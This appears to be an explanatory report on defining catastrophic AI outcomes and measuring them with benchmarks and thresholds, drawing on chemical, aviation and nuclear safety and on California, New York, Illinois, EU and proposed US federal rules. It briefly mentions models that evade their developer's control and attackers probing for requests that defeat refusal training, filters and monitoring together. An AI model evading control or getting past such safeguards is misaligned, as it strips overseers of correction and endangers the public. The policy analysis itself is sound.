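# Turning unwanted AI outcomes into measurable benchmarks before regulatory thresholds are set

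## Outcomes, benchmarks and thresholds: the basic ideas

A regulatory threshold is a value of some measured quantity at which a duty, a restriction or a ban begins. Speed limits and limits on lead in drinking water are thresholds. Governments and companies now want thresholds for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), hoping to prevent its worst possible consequences, such as a mass-casualty attack. Before choosing a threshold, someone has to define the event that the rule should prevent and find a measurement that shows how close a given AI system brings that event.

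### A billion-dollar cyberattack

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent criminals from using an AI system in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The figure comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law that includes property damage above $1 billion from a single incident in its definition of catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The example is slightly broader than the statute, whose cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". A gang that uses a model as its assistant would fall outside that clause.

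The legislature has to settle what counts as the outcome. A billion dollars in damage could mean ransom payments, the cost of rebuilding computers, or the sales that other firms lost because a supplier went offline, and the total depends heavily on which of these it includes. The legislature also has to choose something officials can measure before an attack, such as the share of simulated company networks that a model can break into, because the damage appears only once the attack happens. Finally, someone has to decide what value is too high. Perhaps a 5% success rate on the simulated networks is tolerable and 50% is not, but that depends on how much danger people will accept in exchange for the model's benefits, which no test result can determine.

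The *unwanted outcome* is the event or state of the world that the rule should prevent, here the billion-dollar attack. The *hazard* is what could cause it, here a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. The *harm* is the damage people suffer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as does the European Union's AI Act. A serious hazard can therefore carry a small risk, for instance if the developer keeps the model on its own machines, or if the likely victims have already repaired the flaws.

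To get from hazard to risk, analysts build a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how the hazard becomes harm. A gang gains access to the model, picks a target, breaks in, spreads through the network and shuts it down; the owner loses money. The analyst attaches a frequency, a probability and a size of harm to this chain and multiplies:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success, over a stated period.

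Suppose, using invented figures, that without AI criminals make 200 serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and that each success costs $1.5 billion. Expected harm is then $300 million a year. This is the *baseline*, the risk without the AI system. If the system raises the number of attempts to 300 and doubles the chance of success to two in a thousand, expected harm rises to $900 million a year. The *uplift*, the harm the system adds to the baseline, is $600 million a year. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one billion-dollar attack in a year rises from about 18% to about 45%.

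Before a new model is released, nobody can observe how many attempts it will encourage or how many of them will succeed. Analysts therefore use an *indicator*, an observable quantity that serves as evidence about a risk they cannot observe directly. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that risk thresholds often rest on "key risk indicators" such as the results of model evaluations. It gives the example that a finding that a system can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks might count as an unacceptable risk.

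A *benchmark* in AI research is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different people can test different models and compare the results. Most benchmarks are *capability tests*, which measure what a system can do, regardless of the real-world consequences. One example is the share of simulated networks that a model breaks into. An *outcome benchmark* is a repeatable measurement of how close an unwanted outcome is, or how much the system contributes to it. The rise from 18% to 45% would be such a measurement if anyone could produce the underlying numbers reliably. Both kinds of benchmark can have low *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a set of hacking puzzles has low construct validity if a model scores well because the answers were in its training data.

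A *threshold* is open to interpretation until it has a *trigger*, the exact rule for deciding whether a model has reached it. For example, the threshold "the model can break into a defended company network unaided" could have the trigger "at least three successes in ten trials on a specified network, with $1,000 of computing per trial." Without a shared trigger, two laboratories can agree on the threshold but disagree about whether a model has crossed it, because one allowed ten trials and the other a hundred.

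The risk also depends on *release conditions*, meaning who can use a model and under what safeguards. These range from internal use only to open publication of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Casper and Mindermann (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that once a developer has released the weights, the risks spread across borders irreversibly, and users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. The expected harm from the same model, with the same test score, can therefore differ greatly depending on how it is released.

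Sometimes the multiplication can't give a credible estimate because no one can defend the inputs. A regulator may then prefer a *precursor limit*, which applies to a measurable condition that comes before harm and is set without estimating the harm. In the cyber case, the regulator might forbid public access to any model that reliably writes working attacks on power-grid software.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

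Thresholds for AI come in three main types, which differ in the quantity they limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out the distinction in 2024. Schuett and other colleagues put similar definitions to a panel of experts. They invited 379 specialists, most of them from the expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and 166 took part in September and October 2024.

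A *compute threshold* is set on the amount of calculation used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Compute is the earliest available of the three quantities, because a developer must plan and pay for it before training starts. The statute can therefore also cover a developer who has begun a training run and "intends to use" that much. Outsiders can check the figure too. But compute is only loosely linked to harm, since a count of operations contains no information about hacking, who will have access to the model, or how well the targets defend themselves. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks. Some added that developers can game it, or that it soon goes out of date.

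A *capability threshold* concerns what a model can do, such as break into a defended network without help. Developers can forecast this from earlier models, but they can measure it only once there is a model to test, during training at the earliest. Capability tracks harm more closely than compute does, since an attacker gains little from a model that cannot do the work. However, test scores don't measure the number of attackers or the state of the defences, which also affect harm. The survey defines a capability threshold as covering both the capability and the safeguards adequate to it, and a "red line" as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that others use "capability threshold" for capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it. This narrower usage has the advantage of keeping the measurement separate from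 the remedy.

With a *risk threshold*, the regulator or company states directly how much risk is too much. In the cyber case, the threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by more than one percentage point. On the invented figures above, the rise is 27 points, so the model would far exceed the threshold. Because a risk threshold is defined in terms of harm, it tracks harm as long as the estimate is sound. But a sound estimate comes late, because it needs the capability results, the release conditions, and some view of how attackers and defenders will behave. An estimate made before training will be mostly guesswork. The survey's participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating such risks do not yet exist, which is the main reason risk thresholds, though appealing in principle, see little direct use. A regulator or company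 can also combine the types by first stating a tolerable risk, then working back to the capability level at which a company must act.

So the more closely a quantity relates to damage, the harder it is to know in advance. The survey suggests that specialists would rather use several kinds of threshold, each for its own purpose, than choose one. For example, regulators could use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and capability to decide which of those need stronger safeguards. The survey is a snapshot of opinion from 2024. It also didn't include a question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, which Schuett and colleagues admit may have nudged respondents towards approval, though some volunteered doubts.

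### Two senses of "precede"

A benchmark has to come before a threshold, because a threshold is a value on the benchmark's scale. A limit such as "no more than a 30% success rate" requires an agreed set of networks to attack and an agreed way of scoring the attempts. A legislature that forbids "dangerous cyber capabilities" without either has stated a concern but not yet set a threshold. The measurement also has to be precise enough for the chosen value. If repeated runs of the same test on the same model give anything from 20% to 40%, a cut-off at 30% will sort models partly by luck. Tegmark and colleagues make precise and repeatable measurement a research goal because greater uncertainty requires a cautious regulator to add a larger safety margin, which would also restrict harmless systems.

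The benchmark also has to change before the harm occurs, early enough for people to build safeguards, repair software or hold back a release. A careful tally of losses from AI-assisted attacks would pass the logical test, because it is a scale, in dollars, on which a legislature could set a threshold. But it would fail on timing, because the first reading above $1 billion would be the event the law was meant to prevent.

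Google has tried to build in such a margin. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes how the company released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and reported that the model had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. The threshold concerns significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Test results triggered the alert when the danger had appeared mostly in controlled settings, which is when a warning should come. It is much harder to establish whether the alert was accurate, because if no large attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the test may have measured the wrong thing.

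Warning time also depends on how fast the indicator moves between rounds of testing. Casper and Mindermann write that AI capabilities are rising faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. In cybersecurity, they report, new models abruptly increased the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A jump that large can take a model from well below a cut-off to well above it between one test and the next. Casper and Mindermann want tests and defences to move ahead of attackers. For biological and chemical weapons, they ask for studies of uplift, which come first both logically and in time, together with "practical thresholds" for unacceptable risk.

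### From the Seoul summit to statute

Until 2024 most of this was a matter for specialists. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. "Frontier" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it arrived at them. It would publish the thresholds and explanation in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If safeguards could not keep the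 risks below the thresholds, the company would, in the UK government's summary, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Both senses of "precede" appear in the document. Its closing definitions require that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, so a measure must exist. The companies also promised to monitor how close a model is to a breach, which requires a measure that gives readings before the threshold is reached. The document lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors.

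Companies that promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk could choose how to define them, and most chose capabilities. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an expert assessment that more than 30 governments back. Capability thresholds were common, but many frameworks did not explicitly connect capabilities to effects in the world. Readers had to infer the tolerable level of risk from the company's chosen response, such as restricting access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an advocacy group's assessment of the companies, also found that OpenAI had not explained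 how it defined its thresholds.

Legislators then built on the frameworks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's amended RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Thresholds are also central to the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

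The California statute covers all three quantities but does not set numbers for all of them. It sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which together with annual revenue above $500 million determines which developers have the heaviest duties. It defines the outcome in numbers of deaths, injuries and dollars, but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without specifying a probability. Capability measurements would connect compute to catastrophe, and AGORA's text of the law requires each large developer to define and assess its own capability thresholds. From 2027, a state department must review every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating, and must consider whether developers can apply them before training begins and whether outsiders can verify them. That review does not cover the companies' capability thresholds.

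## How chemical, aviation and nuclear safety derive limits from outcomes

SB 53 leaves AI developers to work out how capabilities could lead to catastrophe. The agencies that regulate chemicals, aircraft and nuclear reactors do more of this analysis themselves. They start from a harm, such as a tumour or a crash, and derive a limit on something an official can check.

### Chemicals: the benchmark dose

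Regulators traditionally set limits on toxic chemicals from the highest dose at which researchers detected no harm in an animal study. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now prefers a different method, for reasons given in its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012). If none of ten animals falls ill at some dose, the true rate of illness at that dose could still be as high as 31%. With fifty healthy animals, it could be as high as 7%. A small study is worse at detecting harm, so it tends to produce a laxer limit. Simulations and reanalyses of older studies found that doses with no detected harm raised the rate of illness by about 5 to 20 percentage points on average.

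The statistician Kenny Crump introduced the term "benchmark dose" in 1984 for an approach that starts by fixing the amount of harm. The EPA defines this dose as the one that produces "a predetermined change in the response rate" of an adverse effect, so "benchmark" here means an amount of harm rather than a set of test tasks.

The analyst first chooses an adverse effect, such as liver tumours, and then a benchmark response, often 10% extra risk, which means the chemical causes the effect in 10% of the animals that would otherwise not have had it. Ten percent is near the smallest effect that most animal cancer studies can detect, so EPA recommends always reporting the dose that produces it, to allow comparison between chemicals. However, 10% is not EPA's default for setting limits. Analysts may choose 5% or less for severe effects, and typically choose 1% for human data.

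Next, the analyst fits a curve to the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this curve describes the data:

extra risk = 1 − exp(−bd), with b = 0.02,

where d is the daily dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Setting the extra risk to 0.10 and solving gives d = −ln(0.9) / 0.02, or about 5.3 milligrams. This is the benchmark dose. Because the study covered a limited number of animals, other curves fit the data almost as well, and some of them reach 10% at a lower dose. The analyst therefore takes the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, say 3.5 milligrams. Finally, the analyst divides by uncertainty factors. A factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, would give a limit of 3.5 / 100 = 0.035 milligrams.

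A benchmark response of 5% would have halved the benchmark dose, from 5.3 milligrams to 2.6. EPA offers no general rule for choosing the benchmark response and asks analysts to justify their choice case by case. A larger study usually narrows the confidence interval and raises its lower bound, so a manufacturer that wants a looser limit has a reason to test more animals.

EPA describes a dose like the 0.035 figure as likely to be "without an appreciable risk", but gives no probability of harm. For many carcinogens, the agency assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, and it draws a straight line down from the lower bound. On that line, 0.035 milligrams would carry an extra risk of up to one in a thousand. Regulators often want cancer risks far below that, so the same experiment could lead to a much stricter limit.

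The method also needs data that show how harm changes with dose. If every dose in a study harms the same share of animals, the benchmark dose could be just below the lowest dose tested or thousands of times smaller. EPA advises analysts to collect more data in that case, because fitting a curve can't supply the missing information.

### Aircraft: one failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft engineers also begin with the harm. *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a "deductive" analysis in which engineers start from "a defined unwanted event" and work back to the equipment failures, errors and weather that could cause it.

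The current version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by their consequences and sets a different frequency limit for each class. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may happen up to about once in a thousand flight hours. A major failure, which may injure passengers, may happen up to about once in 100,000 hours. A hazardous failure, which may kill a small number of people, must happen less than about once in 10 million hours. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each way one could happen must occur less than about once in a billion hours.

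The billion goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. This left one accident per 10 million hours for all such faults together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

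10^-6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts the limit of one event in a billion flight hours into one event in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers test the parts and combine the results. For example, an aircraft might have three hydraulic systems, any one of which is enough to land it, and each might fail once in a thousand hours. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if a fire in a shared compartment disables all three once in a million hours, the aircraft will lose them all about a thousand times as often. For this reason, the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, no single failure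 may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

The agency does not rely on the number alone. The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the billion appears only in the guidance. A calculation that meets it is insufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency also leaves several causes of accidents outside the calculation:

- It considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by the crew. Specialists check instead whether pilots would notice a fault and have time to respond.
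- For complex software, where testing every possible state may be impossible, it accepts "development assurance", a disciplined search for errors in the requirements, design and code.
- Emergency evacuations depend on too many factors for anyone to calculate their probability, so it requires particular design features in the equipment.
- Its definition of external events covers lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage.

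### Reactors: from deaths to damaged cores

In the early years of nuclear power, American regulators could not calculate the probability of a serious accident. They assumed a severe hypothetical accident and relied on containment buildings and distance to protect the public. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), dates the first method for calculating the risk to a 1975 study of American reactors.

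After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety drew up trial goals. The committee compared nuclear power with coal, whose pollution it thought would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours of electricity. For the same output from a nuclear plant, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The history describes choosing such figures as a mainly social and political task.

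The committee also proposed limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, including a goal of at most one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A melt need not kill anyone if the containment building holds. The committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts would be much rarer than that, because of earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of faults. It therefore added a limit on large releases of radioactivity after a melt, so that safety would not depend only on preventing melts.

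The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986, with two health objectives. As a later NRC staff paper restates them, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living near a plant, should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of several industries, operators work to limits of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release per million reactor-years.

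A simplified calculation with partly invented figures shows how the two levels are related. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the health objective, 0.1% of that risk, is one in 2 million. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 years and the containment building fails in one of every 100 such cases, a large release occurs once in a million years. If a large release killed half of the people nearby, each resident's yearly risk would be one in 2 million, which equals the objective. The operator can then concentrate on pumps, valves and power supplies, without predicting the wind or the speed of an evacuation for every design decision.

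Behrens and Özcan call these figures requirements, but according to the NRC paper, the safety goal policy was not a regulation, though it influenced later rules and guidance. France sets a stricter figure for core damage than the United States does, while British regulators mostly ask operators to show that any further reduction in risk would be disproportionately expensive.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, criticizes calculations of nuclear accident risk, citing Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, then revised this to twice as likely. The group adds that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors has proved far less reliable in use than calculated. If recalculation can change a comparison between such similar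 plants that much, a plant that appears to meet a limit by a factor of two or three may not meet it.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

Four conditions made these limits possible. Officials had an outcome they could count and a denominator to divide it by. They could learn from repeated events, or from components that engineers could test separately. A public authority decided how much harm to accept.

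| Field | Outcome | Denominator | Main evidence | Who chose the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Animals or people with a given illness | Dose | Experiments on groups of animals | EPA |
| Aircraft | Failures, graded by severity | Flight hours | Component tests and service records | British regulators, then the FAA |
| Reactors | Deaths, damaged cores, large releases | Reactor-years | Component data and accident models | NRC |

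Only some harms from general-purpose AI can be counted as these methods require. Deaths and financial losses can be counted after a cyberattack just as they can after a plane crash, and Murray and colleagues, who adapt methods from these industries to AI, measure cyber risk in dollars of damage per year. They do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market, which are harder to express as a rate. Applying limits like the FAA's also requires grading failures by severity, which existing AI tests rarely do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. In 79% of the 210, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate.

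A good denominator is harder to find. Flight hours work because hours flown by one type of aircraft are similar enough to average. Conversations with an AI model vary far more. Almost all are harmless, but a single one with a skilled attacker could matter more than the rest combined. A model that gave dangerous help in one conversation out of a billion would match the aviation figure, but with a billion conversations a day it would give such help once a day on average. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can count the conversations. Attempted attacks would be a better denominator, but their number depends on criminals, who may attempt more when a model is more capable.

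Compared with these industries, AI most lacks repeated events and testable components. Murray and colleagues report that data on harm attributable to AI are scarce, which makes risk models difficult to check against experience. They note that for biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound is loose, because by the arithmetic that EPA applies to twenty healthy animals, twenty years without an attack would be compatible with a 17% chance of one every year, even if that chance had stayed constant. Toxicologists can also give animals enough of a chemical to cause visible harm and then extrapolate down to the small doses that people encounter, whereas estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires extrapolating up from simulations and smaller incidents to an event that nobody has observed.

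Testing parts cannot establish how likely a model is to help plan an attack, because that ability has no list of components with known failure rates. A developer might add several safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts, much as an aircraft has three hydraulic systems. But multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and an attacker will search for a request that defeats all of them. Under the FAA's rule, they would count as one safeguard until the developer showed that they were independent. The FAA also keeps human decisions, complex software and deliberate attacks out of its probability calculations, and all three are central to the misuse of AI.

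Common cybercrime is the most favourable case for setting a numerical limit, because attacks happen often and their costs are measured in dollars. Murray and colleagues started there partly because the field is suited to quantification. A limit on AI's contribution to ordinary ransomware losses therefore seems more achievable than one on its contribution to an engineered pandemic.

The lack of a public decision about acceptable AI risk is more a political gap than a technical one. Behrens and Özcan find that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies mostly regulate themselves. A legislature could choose a level now. The British nuclear official F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical criterion for reactor accidents in 1967, eight years before the American study provided a method for calculating the risk. The NRC committee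 defended numerical goals as useful yardsticks even where engineers would have to rely on judgement. But until regulators also settle how to calculate the risk, a developer could meet almost any number by choosing favourable assumptions.

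## Writing the outcome down: the definitions of catastrophe in law

Regulators have to define an outcome before they can settle how to calculate its risk. Two analysts who agree about how often cyberattacks succeed can still report different risks for the same model if only one of them counts a victim's lost sales as damage. Three American states have written almost the same definition of catastrophe into law. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union uses looser terms. In October 2026 the press reported on a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

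### The parts of a definition

To decide whether last year's cyberattacks included the outcome that a legislature wanted to prevent, an official needs to know which kinds of harm count, what unit to measure them in, and how much harm is enough to qualify. These questions are easiest to answer for deaths and for property with a market price, and much harder for harms with no agreed unit, such as a loss of public trust.

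She also needs a rule about causation. If a gang used a chatbot only to translate its ransom note, the chatbot played some part in the attack, but few people would call the result an AI catastrophe. She then needs a rule for adding up losses. Forty attacks that cost $30 million each are either forty moderate losses or one loss of $1.2 billion, depending on whether the law counts by incident or by total. A law that uses totals also needs a time window, because losses that total less than a billion dollars in a month may exceed that amount over a decade. A law about future risk needs a time window too, since almost any event becomes likely over a long enough period.

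The last part is the case the AI system is compared with. Using the invented figures from earlier, an official who compares the system with a world without AI would attribute to it a 27-point rise in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. If rival models already offer criminals the same help, an official who compares the system with those rivals would attribute almost none of that rise to it.

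The FAA's limit for aircraft includes most of these parts: two or more deaths, caused by a failure of the aircraft's systems, less than once in a billion flight hours. If a legislature leaves a part out, developers assessing their own models have to fill it in themselves, at least until a court or regulator corrects them.

### One definition in three states

SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute to" one of two results. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

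- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), repeat this definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical".

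The human part of the definition counts serious injuries as well as deaths in all three statutes, but press accounts sometimes reduce it to 50 deaths. The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* does this for the federal draft, which uses the same figure, though the article itself refers to killing or injuring. Including injuries makes a large difference, because weapons and accidents often injure more people than they kill. A gas attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the definition if deaths and injuries are added together, which is the natural reading. None of the three statutes defines "serious injury", so a developer has to decide whether, say, a week in hospital counts.

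SB 53 counts harm to people and damage to property separately, so an attack that seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both limits. The findings at the start of the bill do not explain why the limits are 50 people and $1 billion, whereas British regulators could show how they reached one failure in a billion flight hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill, sets the threshold for "critical harm" at the death or serious injury of 100 people.

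The dollar limit covers "tangible or intangible property". Stolen trade secrets and erased data therefore count, but the laws give no method for valuing them. A ransom payment is plausibly a loss of property, but it is less clear whether the limit covers income a factory loses while its supplier is offline.

The laws also don't specify a time window. A developer must judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material without knowing whether to consider only the next year or the whole time the model will be in use. The judgment could be very different over these two periods for a model with published weights, because people can keep using it indefinitely.

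The definition provides only a partial baseline for judging what a model adds. It excludes risks from information that anyone can find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot. This prevents developers from each arguing that their own model adds nothing to what the others already provide. However, the exclusion applies only to information, and the laws provide no baseline for the speed and labour that a model adds when it breaks into networks by itself.

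### The European definitions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the risks developers must manage from the events they must report. Article 3 defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the many products that companies build on it.

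This definition is broad enough to include slow harm that never produces a single dramatic event, unlike the American definitions. But it contains no numbers, so two companies could assess the same model and disagree about whether the risk is systemic. The accompanying code of practice narrows the question by naming four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

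A *serious incident* is an event or malfunction involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. Because one death is enough, a chatbot that contributed to a user's suicide could cause a serious incident in Europe while remaining far below the American threshold for catastrophe. The low threshold makes sense for collecting information, since a regulator learns little if it hears only about disasters.

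### The draft federal bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes obligations for developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The framework describes catastrophic risk as a contribution to "significant death, injury, or damage". Its main text gives no figure, but a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53. The framework prioritizes four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate any of the other three.

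In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill's central test would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk must arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A November briefing from the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes an early, private draft that competes with several other proposals, so its wording may change.

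Critics have focused on harms that fall below or outside these limits. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that might kill or seriously injure only a few people, and that the draft leaves out AI-powered fraud. California's definition does include theft by false pretence, if the model commits it without human oversight and the loss is large enough. The draft reportedly also drops chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

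Anthropic defends these as "sensible policies" that it has advocated since June. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a spokesperson adds that the bill would require developers to test their models, share the findings and let in independent evaluators, and would give the government power to block dangerous releases. This partly answers the objection about smaller harms, because the developers' duties would apply long before a model met the test for a block. A legislature can reasonably demand stronger grounds for stopping a product than for inspecting it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" and went further than other leading developers had gone. According to CNA, he also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

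The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that gives skilled biologists substantial help in making a pathogen, and that a group would need two years to use this help in an attack. The risk is foreseeable, but a court might well find that it is not imminent. By the time it is, the weights will have been public for many months and nobody will be able to recall them. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, an agency could seek a remedy once an assessment found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and imminence was mentioned only as a ground for faster, provisional action. If the press has described the draft accurately, Anthropic has made its own proposal considerably narrower.

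### Hard cases

The definitions differ in ways that appear only when someone applies them to an event. The table lists the parts of each definition, using press descriptions for the draft bill.

| Part | California, New York and Illinois | EU systemic risk | EU serious incident | Draft federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Death, serious injury, property damage or loss | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Death, harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breached rights, harm to property or environment | Death, serious injury, damage |
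| Unit and quantity | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | None | One person; otherwise "serious" | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Causal link | Material contribution, by three routes | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Direct or indirect | Three narrower routes |
| Counting rule | Single incident | Spread at scale | Each incident | Not reported |
| Time window | None | None | None; the harm has occurred | "Imminent" |
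| Comparison case | Public information, excluding other AI models | None stated | None | Not reported |

If an AI agent alone carried out an attack that cost $900 million, the loss would not be catastrophic under the state laws because of their quantity clause. In Europe the same loss would surely be "serious harm to property". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* uses the $900 million figure to criticise the federal draft, under which a model could pose a foreseeable risk of that much damage and not be blocked.

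The gap is smaller when officials look ahead than when they look back, because nobody can predict a loss to the dollar. Suppose analysts think an attack would most likely cost around $900 million and are 90% sure the cost would fall between $300 million and $2.7 billion. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical in multiples of the central figure, the loss has about a 44% chance of exceeding $1 billion. Whether an official could block the model would then depend on how likely the attack was and how soon it might come. A developer with a motive to stay below the limit could still do so easily by lowering its central estimate and narrowing the range.

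Suppose that criminals use AI agents to steal $2 million from each of a thousand small firms. The total is $2 billion, twice the California limit, but it doesn't count if the thefts are separate, because the law requires a "single incident". None of the three state laws defines an incident. A prosecutor could argue that the thefts were one incident if one agent ran the whole campaign from one set of instructions, but not if a thousand unconnected gangs carried them out. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that, as Goodwin notes, the governor vetoed in 2024, was worded differently. It counted the damage from a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

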